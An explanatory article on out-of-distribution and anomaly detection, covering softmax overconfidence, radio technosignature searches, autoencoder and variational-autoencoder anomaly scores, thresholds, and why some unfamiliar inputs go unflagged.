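# Out-of-distribution detection: why anomaly detectors can flag unseen inputs but cannot say what they mean

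## What does it mean for an input to be unlike the training data?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different population than the model's training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017. The wider field of anomaly detection looks for rare or ill-fitting items in any sort of data, and *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) traces its first formal definitions to the nineteenth century. Banks use these methods to catch card fraud, manufacturers use them to find damaged products, and astronomers use them on surveys too large for anyone to look through. In each case, the software flags an item and a person has to decide whether the flag matters.

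### The training distribution

A model learns from examples drawn from particular sources, such as certain cameras, one country or a few years of records. The training distribution is the population these examples come from, including how often each kind of input occurs in it. Developers commonly assume that the inputs a model receives in use will come from the same population, which researchers call the closed-world assumption. If it holds, a test on held-back examples gives a fair estimate of how often the model will be right, but otherwise the estimate is of little use. RBC Borealis, the AI research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada, gives the example of a program that classifies English restaurant reviews as positive or negative. If it receives a text in Hungarian, it will still return one of those two answers.

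A classifier computes a raw score z for each label in its training set, and a standard formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of label k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all the labels. The probabilities of the known labels always add up to one, so no probability is left for "none of these". Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs receives a photograph of an airplane and computes a score of 4 for cat and 1 for dog. The softmax then gives "cat" a probability of 95 percent. If both scores were ten points lower, at −6 and −9, the probability would still be 95 percent, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

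The airplane example comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), but the numbers are invented. A classifier learns whatever features separate its labels. If an airplane happens to share one of the features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier can be confident about it, even though the airplane looks little like either animal.

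Inputs can differ from the training data in more than one way. In a semantic shift, a new class appears, like the airplane. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, as when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night. According to Yang and colleagues, most OOD research concerns new classes because people usually want a model to keep working when the lighting changes. In medical imaging, they may prefer a model that rejects any unusual input.

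*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the example of a traffic-sign reader in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the conditions the reader's makers planned for. A rare European sign lies inside them, but the training set may hold too few pictures of it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that the training set covers. Hodge and colleagues count all three cases as OOD in one sense or another, but a detector that compares inputs with the training data has no reason to flag the third, because that sign is in the training data.

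### A detector beside the classifier

A common remedy is to run a separate detector alongside the classifier to screen its inputs. When the detector flags an input, the system can refuse to answer or pass the case to a person. Yang and colleagues describe a food classifier that should reject a selfie, and a self-driving car that should return control to the driver when something unfamiliar appears on the road.

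Many methods take the easier route of using the classifier's own confidence, treating an input as foreign if its highest softmax probability is low. Li and colleagues object that this measures uncertainty about which known label to assign, not whether the input belongs to the known population. A classifier may give a blurred cat similar probabilities of being a cat or a dog, even though the image is typical of the training data, while it may assign the airplane one of the known labels with high confidence.

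Examining the classifier's internal features does not necessarily help. In one of their experiments, they trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it images of dogs and measured how far its internal features for the dogs were from those for the training images. Ranking images by that distance separated dogs from familiar images with a score of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network had not learned to distinguish cats from dogs because its training did not require it.

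Li and colleagues report that the simplest confidence-based method remains competitive on the standard benchmarks. But their argument gives a good reason to want a detector trained on the inputs alone, without labels. Such detectors also fail, in different ways.

### Anomaly, outlier, novelty

The terminology is inconsistent. Ruff and colleagues explain the usual distinctions with cats as the normal population. A dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different population. A LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an outlier because it is an improbable member of the normal population. A newly created breed is a novelty because the population of cats has itself changed. They then call all three anomalies because the methods for detecting them are essentially the same.

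Other papers define these terms differently, so a reader has to check the definitions in each one. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) calls a zebra among horses an anomaly and reserves "out-of-distribution" for inputs that belong to none of the training classes. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some researchers use "out-of-distribution" only for new classes, while others include changes of style, context or domain.

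An OOD input comes from a different population than the training data, while an anomaly is rare or fits poorly with a chosen description of normal data. The LaPerm is an anomaly but not OOD, because it is still a cat. An input can also be OOD without being an anomaly, since a dog with a cat-like coat can be closer to a given cat, pixel by pixel, than another cat is. A detector can only measure how well an input fits the description, so any conclusion about where the input came from has to be inferred from that fit.

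### Listening for transmitters

The search for extraterrestrial radio signals shows these problems unusually clearly. Its largest programme, Breakthrough Listen, looks for technosignatures, meaning evidence of technology from beyond Earth. It began in July 2015 with a ten-year, $100 million commitment, and by March 2026 its storage systems held about 31 petabytes of data (MacMahon and Czech, 2026, *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen*).

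Most of the radio work uses spectrograms, which are images of received power with frequency along one axis and time along the other. A transmitter that broadcasts in a very narrow band shows up as a thin line. Astronomers know of no natural process that should produce lines so narrow. They expect a distant transmitter's line to slant, because its planet and the Earth both rotate and orbit, and their motion changes the received frequency through the Doppler effect.

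Satellites, phones and local transmitters also produce thin lines, filling telescope data with radio-frequency interference (RFI). Pardo, Poznanski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using anomaly detection to search for technosignatures in Breakthrough Listen observations* that our best guess about alien signals is that they would resemble human ones.

Direction can separate a target's signal from nearby interference. Single-dish telescopes therefore observe in an ON/OFF cadence. In *The Robots are Coming*, Croft (2026) describes this as three rounds of five minutes pointing at the target followed by five minutes at a comparison position. A signal from the target should appear in the three ON scans and be absent from the three OFF scans. Nearby interference tends to leak in wherever the dish points, so it should appear in both. *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with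 FAST* (2026) explains that the Chinese telescope FAST can make the comparison simultaneously, keeping its central beam on the target while six outer beams record the surroundings.

The cadence filter removes almost every signal. *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues, 2025) describes observations of an interstellar comet made the day before its closest approach to Earth. The search software found 471,198 drifting signals, and nine remained after the cadence filter. The team inspected those nine by eye and attributed them all to radio-frequency interference (RFI). Some were visible in the OFF scans after all, and some matched known contaminants.

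### Why not train a classifier on real examples?

Croft writes that the programme has few true signals to work with apart from those of spacecraft such as Voyager, which are examples of human engineering. Researchers make up for the shortage by adding simulated signals to real telescope data and training a classifier on the result, so it learns the signal shapes that somebody thought to simulate.

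Imran (2026), in *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector*, trained an image classifier on the simulated signals from a public Breakthrough Listen competition, froze it, and tested it on other shapes inserted into real backgrounds. It caught up to 90 percent of bright S-shaped lines. But at every brightness he tried, it flagged signals that pulsed on and off or swept across the band in a burst about as rarely as it flagged empty sky. The classifier also used only the ON scans, and at one brightness it accepted 63 percent of one kind of steeply slanting interference, which a comparison with the OFF scans might have exposed.

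Astronomers routinely search for thin slanting lines, a shape they know, without knowing the place or frequency. Imran therefore goes too far in saying that if anyone knew what a technosignature looked like, there would be no need to search for it. The argument does hold for a signal of unknown form, because a classifier needs examples of its target and nobody has any. An anomaly detector avoids this problem by modelling the ordinary data instead.

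It also matters whether the training set contains only normal items. Sometimes someone has checked that it does, but more often the set is an unlabelled mixture. Ruff and colleagues write this mixture as (1 − η)P⁺ + ηP⁻, where P⁺ is the normal population, P⁻ the anomalous one, and η the share of contamination. As η grows, the detector's model of normal data covers more of the anomalies it is supposed to flag.

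A radio archive is a mixture of this kind. Croft thinks it conceivable that the Breakthrough Listen archive already contains a real technosignature that nobody has recognised. One faint signal among billions of snippets would hardly change a model trained on all of them, though a common one might. Interference is so plentiful that a detector trained on the archive will learn much of it as normal. This helps the detector ignore familiar interference, but it can still flag a signal from an unfamiliar satellite.

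### Scores, thresholds and counts

Detectors usually compute an anomaly score, a number that is higher for less familiar inputs, rather than give a plain yes or no. An autoencoder, for instance, bases its score on how badly it reconstructs the input. Someone chooses a threshold, and the system flags any input that scores above it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes this as a hypothesis test on a single input. The null hypothesis is that the input came from the training distribution, and the alternative is that it came from some other distribution in a family of candidates.

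Each input falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it was of interest and whether the system flagged it. Imran's validation data, for example, had 12,000 samples, 1,200 of them with a simulated signal. His score measures resemblance to known signals, while an anomaly score measures unfamiliarity, but the same four groups apply. He set the threshold so that 99 percent of the signal-free samples scored below it.

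| | Signal present | No signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 663 (true positives) | 108 (false positives) | 771 |
| Not flagged | 537 (false negatives) | 10,692 (true negatives) | 11,229 |
| Total | 1,200 | 10,800 | 12,000 |

Recall is the share of interesting inputs that the system flags, here 663 of 1,200, or 55 percent. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are interesting, here 663 of 771, or 86 percent. The base rate is the share of all inputs that are interesting, here 10 percent.

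Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, comes to about 95 percent in this table, which sounds excellent until one notices that a system that never flagged anything would reach 90. The rarer the signals, the closer that idle system comes to a perfect mark. (Some papers on anomaly detection count the normal inputs as the positives, which turns recall and precision around.)

The 86 percent can't be assumed to hold in a telescope search. The competition's organisers put a signal into a tenth of these samples. Precision falls as signals become rarer, and nobody knows how rare they are in the sky. People also have to decide what counts as "of interest". An uncatalogued satellite would be a false positive in a search for aliens, even though someone who tracks satellites would want to find it.

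Croft compares a signal that survives the filters to a piece of gravel stuck in the tread of a shoe, which differs from the millions of other stones on the path only in having fitted the gap. An astronomer who opens a flagged spectrogram knows that its score crossed a threshold that somebody chose. The cause might be a distant transmitter, a fault in the receiver or a new kind of phone mast. Every user of such a detector has to work out how much they can infer about the cause from the flag, and where to find the rest of the answer.

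## How do autoencoders and variational autoencoders score unfamiliar inputs?

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input to a short code and then reconstructs the input from that code. After training on normal data, it should reconstruct normal inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of the reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is similar but uses probabilities, and it offers several possible scores.

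### Compressing and rebuilding

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, describe the network as two functions. The encoder g maps an input x, which is a list of n numbers, to a code g(x) with fewer numbers. The decoder h maps the code back to a list of n numbers, x̂ = h(g(x)). The reconstruction error is usually the mean squared error between the two lists:

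error(x) = (1/n) × [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²]

Suzuki (2026), in *Autoencoder-based framework for anomaly detection in stellar spectra*, applied this method to starlight. Each spectrum consists of 4,563 brightness values, one per wavelength. The encoder reduces them in stages to 2,048, 512, 128, 32 and then 10 numbers, and the decoder goes through the same stages in reverse. At each stage, the network multiplies the numbers by a table of weights and adds a constant to each result. At every stage but the last, it then replaces negative results with zero. Without these replacements, the whole network would reduce to a single multiplication and addition, and could only learn straight-line relationships.

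Training starts from arbitrary weights. The software takes a small batch of spectra (32 in Suzuki's case), rebuilds them and computes the average error. It then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce that error, adjusts all the weights and moves on to the next batch. The spectra don't need labels, because the correct output for each spectrum is the spectrum itself. Suzuki trained on 2,000 spectra at a time and kept another 770 aside. The error on those 770 fell along with the training error, so the network had not just memorised its examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and scoring a new input takes one pass through the network.

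The network should rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly because its code is short. If the code also had 4,563 numbers, the network could copy its input and rebuild anything, however strange. Ten numbers can't hold 4,563 unrelated values, so training can reduce the error only by using the ten numbers for patterns that many spectra share. This approach suits stars because temperature, surface gravity and chemical composition determine most of a star's spectrum. Random noise differs from one measurement to the next and doesn't fit into the code, which is why Suzuki's rebuilt spectra were smoother than the originals.

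The network tends to lose rare features in the same way. One star in the collection had strong absorption bands from carbon molecules, which most of the training spectra lacked, and those bands accounted for most of its reconstruction error. But Suzuki warns that the network may learn to reproduce a recurring instrument fault, because the fault is a pattern that spectra share.

*Anomaly scores for generative models* (2019) explains the reasoning geometrically. Normal data lie on a surface in the space of possible inputs, and training teaches the network to reproduce points on that surface. The score works if anomalies lie off the surface. This is an assumption, since the network has never seen the anomalies, and in fact it reconstructs some unfamiliar inputs well.

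### An example with two thermometers

Bouman and Heskes use a two-dimensional case, small enough to work by hand, in which all the normal points lie on a diagonal line. For example, suppose two thermometers hang in the same room, and let x₁ and x₂ be their readings in degrees above or below the room's usual temperature. The room's temperature varies with a standard deviation of one degree, and each thermometer has its own random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. The two readings are then nearly equal, so a plot of one against the other shows a narrow band of points along the diagonal.

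An autoencoder with a one-number code can encode each pair of readings as their average, g(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/2, and reconstruct both readings as that average, h(y) = (y, y). On the plot, this moves each point to the nearest point on the diagonal.

- The point (0.6, 0.4) has the code 0.5 and becomes (0.5, 0.5). Its error is (0.1² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.01.
- The point (2, 0) has the code 1 and becomes (1, 1). Its error is (1² + 1²)/2 = 1.

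In general the error is (x₁ − x₂)²/4, so it depends only on how far the thermometers disagree.

The network learns to compute the average during training, without anyone specifying it. Suppose it starts by copying the first reading into the code and rebuilding the second as zero. The point (0.6, 0.4) then becomes (0.6, 0), with an error of 0.08, and the average error over all normal readings is about 0.5. Each adjustment of the weights turns the line of rebuilt points a little towards the diagonal, where the average error is 0.005. Bouman and Heskes cite a 1989 proof that a fully trained autoencoder without the zeroing step always finds the directions in which the data vary most, as does principal component analysis, a much older statistical method. Networks with the zeroing step can bend the line into a curve, which is the main reason to use them on spectra or photographs.

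### From an error to a flag

Whether an error of 1 is large depends on the errors of normal inputs. A common rule, which Imran used for his classifier, is to set the threshold at a high percentile of the scores on normal data held back from training. At the 99th percentile, which is about 0.033 for the thermometers, one normal reading in a hundred raises a false alarm. The error for the reading (0.6, 0.4) is below that threshold, while the error for (2, 0) is about 30 times the threshold.

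The percentile has a different effect if it comes from the data under search. Suzuki computed errors for 6,522 spectra and found a median of about 0.00016 and a 99th percentile of about 0.001. A threshold there would flag some 65 spectra, and it would flag the same number if every star in the collection were ordinary. (Suzuki set no threshold and instead looked at the five largest errors from each of ten networks.)

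Another rule sets the threshold at the mean of the errors on normal data plus λ times their standard deviation. Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (2026) use it in *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* to watch for wear in simulated aircraft engines, and give 2.5 as an example value of λ. Their autoencoder compresses ten consecutive operating cycles of readings from 21 sensors into four numbers. They trained it on the first 85 percent of each engine's life, assuming the engine was still healthy then.

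If errors followed a bell curve, λ = 2.5 would flag 0.6 percent of normal inputs. Squared errors usually don't, because they can't fall below zero and they have a long tail on the high side. In the thermometer example, the normal errors have a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.007, so the threshold is about 0.023. About 3.3 percent of normal readings exceed it, more than five times the bell-curve rate. Counting false alarms on held-out data is therefore safer than inferring them from λ.

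Sánchez and colleagues flagged 98 percent of the windows they had labelled as degraded and 3.4 percent of the healthy ones on the simplest of their four sets of engines. Because only 0.8 percent of all windows were degraded, about four in five flags were false alarms. The team accept this because an unnecessary inspection costs far less than a missed fault. A larger λ would give fewer false alarms but more misses, and the right balance depends partly on how many alarms people have time to check.

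Both rules work better with held-out data than with the training data. Training fits the weights to particular examples, so errors on those examples tend to be lower than errors on new normal inputs, and a threshold based on them flags more normal inputs than the user intended. *Latent Cluster Separation as a Regularizer for Lifelong Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a detector that sets its threshold to the largest error on its most recent training data. That rule is simple, but a single outlier in the training data can raise the threshold for every later input.

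### Adding probabilities

A plain autoencoder assigns each input exactly one code, and nothing controls how the codes are arranged. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which treats the code as uncertain. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and the network draws the number at random from the normal distribution with that mean and variance. It does this by drawing ε from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and computing z = μ + σε. Because this formula is ordinary arithmetic, the training software can still work out how a change in μ or σ would affect the result.

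The decoder also outputs a distribution, which for continuous data is usually a normal distribution centred on the rebuilt input. A VAE also needs a prior, p(z), an assumed distribution of codes that is usually the standard normal. To generate data, the model draws a code from the prior, decodes it, and draws an input from the resulting distribution. The probability p(x) of an input is how readily this process would produce it.

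That probability would make a natural anomaly score, but computing it exactly means averaging over every possible code, which is not feasible for a deep network. Training instead maximises a quantity that can never exceed log p(x), called the evidence lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution of codes for the input x, and E is the average over codes drawn from it. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The bound falls below log p(x) by the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the exact distribution of codes that could have produced x, so a more accurate encoder gives a tighter bound.

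The first term on the right is larger when the reconstruction is better. If the decoder's distribution is normal with a fixed variance s², then log p(x | z) is a constant minus the squared distance between x and its reconstruction, divided by 2s². That squared distance is the plain autoencoder's error.

The second term penalises codes that stray from the prior. With normal distributions, each number in the code contributes ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). This penalty is 0 for μ = 0 and σ = 1, when that number carries no information about the input. It is 2 for μ = 2 and σ = 1, and about 1.8 for μ = 0 and σ = 0.1. Placing a code far from zero or specifying it precisely therefore raises the penalty, and training favours doing so only if the reconstruction term improves by more.

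Many versions, called β-VAEs, multiply the second term by a weight β, with β = 1 giving the bound above. *Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection* (2026) notes that a larger β encourages the codes to lie in a compact region near zero. If β is too large, all inputs get nearly the same code, and the decoder can only return something like the average input. As β approaches zero, the encoder can shrink its variances and scatter its codes freely, and the VAE behaves much like a plain autoencoder.

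### Several scores from one network

The simplest score is the mean squared error between an input and its reconstruction, which does not use the VAE's probabilities. *Latent Cluster Separation as a Regularizer for Lifelong Anomaly Detection* trains a VAE with both terms of its loss, then scores inputs using only this error.

An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, proposed scoring inputs with the first term of the bound. Their method encodes an input and draws several codes from the resulting distribution. The decoder turns each code into a mean and a variance for every number in the input. The method then computes how probable the input is under each of these distributions and takes the average. It flags the input as an anomaly if the average is low.

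The decoder's variances give this score an advantage when some measurements are noisier than others. Suppose a thermometer reading is one degree away from its reconstructed value. If the decoder assigns that reading a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, the error lowers the log probability by 50, but with a standard deviation of one degree it lowers it by only 0.5. Plain squared error counts both errors equally unless someone chooses weights for them. An and Cho tested their score on handwritten digits, treating each digit in turn as the anomaly, and on network intrusion records. They report that it outperformed ordinary autoencoders and principal component analysis. The idea is still in use, for example in *LPCVAE* (2025), a detector for time series.

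For continuous measurements, the threshold still has to come from scores on normal data, because the decoder gives a probability density, which depends on the units and can exceed 1. An and Cho also argue that a probability makes the threshold easier to choose because 1 percent means the same thing for any data, but this is wrong for densities. If each thermometer has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees Celsius, the reading (0.6, 0.4) has a density of about 5.9 when rebuilt as (0.5, 0.5). In Fahrenheit, the same reading would have a density of about 1.8.

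A detector can also use the whole bound as its score, or the position of the code alone. The thermometer example shows how these scores differ. In this simple case we can work out the best possible encoder exactly, and with it the bound equals log p(x). The table adds a third reading, (3, 3), from a day when the room is three degrees hotter than usual and both thermometers agree.

| Reading | Squared error, plain autoencoder | Reconstruction term | KL term | Bound | Distance of mean code from zero |
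|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.01 | 1.27 | 2.28 | −1.01 | 0.50 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | −97.73 | 2.65 | −100.38 | 1.00 |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 2.25 | 6.61 | −4.36 | 2.99 |

Squared error, the reconstruction term and the bound all rate (2, 0), where the thermometers disagree, as the most unusual input. Of these three scores, only the bound also rates (3, 3) as more unusual than (0.6, 0.4), because the penalty for a code far from zero outweighs the slightly better reconstruction. The code's distance from zero flags the hot day, (3, 3), but misses the disagreement, because the encoder averages the readings in (2, 0) to a code of 1, which is quite normal.

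Measuring a code's distance from zero makes sense only if the codes of normal data follow the prior, and *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series across Heterogeneous Domains* (2025) points out that they usually don't at the end of training. *VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates* (2026) describes a score that avoids this problem by encoding all the training data and averaging the distances from a new code to its three nearest neighbours. Distances between a plain autoencoder's codes can also be measured, but Suzuki cautions that they are hard to interpret because training doesn't regulate how the codes are arranged.

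Scores based on the code alone have the practical advantage of needing only the encoder. At the Large Hadron Collider, electronic filters called triggers have about a microsecond to decide which particle collisions to keep. In *Chopping and distilling variational autoencoders for real-time anomaly detection*, Cohen, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed the decoder and trained a smaller model to imitate the encoder's score. This combination gave the smallest models that performed as well as the full VAE, and some performed better.

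No single score is best in every case. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in NSL-KDD Using β-VAE* (2026) compared reconstruction error with distance to neighbouring latent codes on network traffic. Distance could perform as well as or better than reconstruction error, depending on β and the number of neighbours, and the two scores complemented each other for some samples. Choosing such settings based on their results requires some labelled anomalies, which people who use anomaly detection often don't have.

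### Unusual compared with what?

Suppose the second thermometer had been stuck at zero while the training data were collected. The normal points would lie along the horizontal axis, and an autoencoder would learn to rebuild any reading as (x₁, 0). The reading (2, 0) would then have an error of zero, while (0.6, 0.4) would have an error of 0.08 and be flagged. Changing the training data therefore reverses which of the two readings is flagged.

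Suzuki found something similar when he trained ten autoencoders of identical design on different random selections from the same 2,770 stellar spectra. Two of the networks reconstructed one carbon star worse than any other of the 6,522 spectra, but four reconstructed it fairly well. The training set of the most successful network included stars with weaker versions of the same carbon features. Suzuki suggests that these were enough for the network to extrapolate to the stronger ones.

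The choice of measurements matters too. In *Anomaly Hunter for Alerts (AHA)*, Iskandarli, Lintott and colleagues (2026) looked for odd objects in the output of the Zwicky Transient Facility, a sky survey that issues about a million alerts a night for changes in brightness. They built one autoencoder for summary features of each object, such as its recent brightness and its distance from the nearest galaxy, one for small images, and one for light curves, which record brightness over time. Their 5,294 objects with known classifications were mostly ordinary supernovae, or exploding stars, with 186 "exotic" objects of other kinds.

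The team ran all three on live alerts from 1 to 25 December 2025.

| Data | Numbers in the input | Numbers in the code | Threshold | Objects flagged | What tended to get flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 22 | 8 | 0.02 | 206 | Wrong or missing host galaxy, extreme recent change in brightness |
| Images | 12,288 | 8,192 | 0.07 | 127 | Faint or missing host galaxy, noisy images |
| Light curves | 352 | 8 | 0.2 | 359 | No clear peak, isolated sharp peaks, changes lasting years |

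The team set the thresholds using anomalies instead of normal data. For the features and the images, they looked at the ten objects with the highest errors in a test set, judged which were anomalous, and used the lowest error among the anomalous ones. For the light curves, they chose a value below which ordinary supernovae with broad peaks began to dominate the ranking. The image autoencoder also differs from the textbook design. Its code has two thirds as many numbers as the input, so the compression is not tight enough to ensure that unfamiliar images are reconstructed badly.

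The three autoencoders' lists had little in common. The features and light-curve lists shared 16 objects, the features and image lists shared 11, and the image and light-curve lists shared 6. Only one object appeared on all three. Croft, a co-author, writes that an object with a strange light curve often looked ordinary in its images, and vice versa. For example, if an object brightens steadily for two years, each image shows a point of light near a galaxy, much like a supernova, and the unusual brightening is visible only across the sequence.

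Missing data probably explain part of the disagreement. Many alerts lack a usable light curve, an image or some of the features, and an autoencoder can't flag an alert that lacks the data it needs. When the team tried a single model that needed all three kinds of data, they had to discard about half of each night's alerts. Counting the overlap only among objects that all three autoencoders had scored would have been more informative. The team also reports that the three had no anomalies in common in earlier tests, but each autoencoder had its own test set and the team compared only the top ten, so a match was unlikely.

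The results also depended on the team's choice of ordinary supernovae as the normal population. According to an automatic classifier, 86 of the objects flagged on features and 140 of those flagged on light curves were active galactic nuclei, the bright centres of galaxies where a black hole is drawing in matter. Astronomers know of a great many such galaxies, which counted as anomalies here because they are not supernovae.

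Croft reports that the system produced 87 unusual supernova candidates in 25 days. According to the original paper, the autoencoders flagged 313 objects that the automatic classifier had labelled as supernovae, and the team then inspected these by hand. They recommended 175 for follow-up and gave 87 the highest priority, mainly because their brightness had kept changing over several years and nobody had yet classified them from a spectrum. Many of the top candidates from the light-curve autoencoder were at the same position as a known or suspected cataclysmic variable, a white dwarf star that flares up as it pulls gas from a companion. The light curve of such a star is very odd for a supernova but may be typical of a cataclysmic variable.

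## Why do some unfamiliar inputs pass as normal?

A detector can also miss an input that looks nothing like its training data by giving it a low anomaly score. These misses are harder to notice than false alarms because nobody reviews the inputs that a detector leaves unflagged. An autoencoder can accurately reconstruct inputs unlike any it was trained on, which keeps the reconstruction error low. A probability model can assign higher probability to unfamiliar inputs than to its own training data.

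### Far out on the learned line

In the thermometer example, the reconstruction error depends only on how far the two readings disagree. Suppose a fire breaks out and both thermometers read 100 degrees above the room's usual temperature. Because the readings agree, the error for (100, 100) is zero, the lowest possible. The fire therefore scores as more normal than any training reading in which the thermometers differed even slightly.

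Bouman and Heskes prove that every fully trained linear autoencoder, meaning one without the zeroing step, has this flaw. With a code of d numbers, it moves each input to the nearest point on a d-dimensional plane (a line if d is 1). Let V be a matrix whose d columns are directions along the plane, each of length one and at right angles to the others, so that VᵀV is the identity matrix. The network rebuilds an input x as xVVᵀ. Any point a on the plane equals cVᵀ for some list c of d numbers, and therefore

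aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

The error is zero no matter how large the numbers in c are, so an input on the plane can be arbitrarily far from every training example and still produce no error. Training on the data determines the plane's direction but does not limit how far it extends.

Unfamiliar inputs can still pass as normal when the network includes the zeroing step. Each unit outputs zero on one side of some boundary in the input space. An input that moves outward in a straight line eventually crosses the last of these boundaries. Beyond that point, the network acts as a single linear map, which may come close to reproducing its input.

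Bouman and Heskes tested this on synthetic two-dimensional points, using small networks with a one-number code. When the training data formed a single cloud, a region of near-perfect reconstruction extended well beyond it, with lower errors than in much of the area the data occupied. Points scattered along a parabola produced even larger regions. On the single cloud, the sigmoid, a smooth function that levels off at both ends, worked better than the zeroing step because its outputs can't keep growing with the input. But deep networks that use sigmoids are hard to train.

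### Between the clusters

These failures come from extrapolating beyond the data. A network can also interpolate between groups of normal data and accurately reconstruct points in the gap. When the normal data formed two separate clouds, even the sigmoid network reconstructed points in a band between them with lower error than many normal points.

Bouman and Heskes then trained an image autoencoder on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of two numbers. Because the code was so small, they could search it exhaustively with a grid. They decoded each grid point into an image, passed that image through the whole network and measured the error. Away from the codes of the training digits, they found an image with an error of 0.014 that shared some strokes with the training digits but didn't resemble any of them. The lowest error for a real digit was 8.47. (These errors must be totals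 over the image, because the pixels run from 0 to 1 and a mean could not exceed 1.) A network trained on 0 and 1 gave an error of 0.022 for a blend of the two digits and at least 1.61 for real ones.

The decoder drew these images, so they are unusually easy for the network to reproduce. They show that the detector has gaps, but not that real inputs often fall into them. Some extrapolation is also desirable. The second network rebuilt a steeply slanted 1 that was rare in its training data, and most users would call that digit normal.

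Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, repeated the experiment on 4, 5 and 7 with real digits as the anomalies. They measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). The original design reached 0.866. A detector with serious gaps can therefore do quite well on average, which makes the gaps easy to overlook. With a longer code of nine numbers, the AUC rose to 0.893, but the network still rebuilt the digit 1 well, even though it had never trained on that digit.

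In Bouman and Heskes's experiments, the gaps depended on the random starting weights and on the choice of digits. Some disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Without labelled anomalies, a user cannot accurately predict whether a particular network will fail on future data.

### Copying, shared features and contaminated data

Other researchers have proposed different causes, such as the identity shortcut, in which the network learns to copy its input instead of learning what normal data look like. A short enough code should prevent copying, but Bouman and Heskes found that unfamiliar inputs could pass as normal even with a code of only two numbers.

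An experiment in particle physics supports the same conclusion. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025), the CMS Collaboration, which runs one of the large detectors at CERN, trained an autoencoder on simulated jets, or sprays of particles, from events that produce top quarks. Eight numbers described each jet, and the autoencoder compressed these to a code of six. The goal was to flag "semivisible" jets, a hypothetical kind in which some particles are dark matter and escape the detector. The AUC was close to 0.5, and cutting the code to five, four, three or two numbers made no real difference.

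The AUC rose early in that training, then fell back towards 0.5 as the network kept improving its reconstruction of ordinary jets. The network was trained only to reduce its error on normal data, and past a certain point the changes that did this also reduced its error on the anomalies.

Another proposed cause is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs share low-level features. Photographs of very different things contain the same edges and smooth patches, so a network that can reproduce these can also reproduce many images unlike those it was trained on. Bouman and Heskes mention this idea without refuting it, and it fits well with their own explanation, since shared features would explain why real unfamiliar inputs end up on or near the surface that the network has learned. A spectrogram with a strange arrangement of thin lines might similarly pass as normal because the network has already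 learned to reproduce thin lines from examples of interference.

Contaminated training data also cause some unfamiliar inputs to pass as normal, but cleaning the data wouldn't be enough, because the proof for linear autoencoders holds even when every training example is normal.

### Too much range or too little

Yamaç and colleagues argue that reconstruction can go wrong in two opposite ways. Their theory concerns normal data that come in several components. Suppose, for example, that only one of two machines runs at a time, and that x₁ and x₂ are their power readings. Every normal point then lies on the horizontal or vertical axis.

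The ideal network would rebuild only points on the two axes. A linear network can't do this, because if it rebuilds (3, 0) and (0, 3) exactly, it must also rebuild their sum, (3, 3), which would mean both machines are running. The network can therefore rebuild too broad a range of inputs, and anomalies within that range go unflagged. Yamaç and colleagues call this failure join blindness, after the join, the smallest plane that contains all the components. They count both the interpolation and the extrapolation found by Bouman and Heskes as examples of it.

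A network with too little capacity may keep only what the components have in common. Here the axes share only the point (0, 0), so in the extreme case the network would return (0, 0) for every input and raise false alarms about normal readings. This is called meet preference. It explains why shortening the code is not a safe way to fix the first failure, and why a longer code helped with the digits.

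In one set of tests, a VAE trained on sharp photographs rebuilt the most heavily blurred images with a mean squared error almost nine times lower than for the sharp originals. Blurring had removed the details that the VAE couldn't reproduce. Across seven tests with blurred images, the AUC of its error score averaged 0.133, so treating low error as the sign of an anomaly would have made a decent detector.

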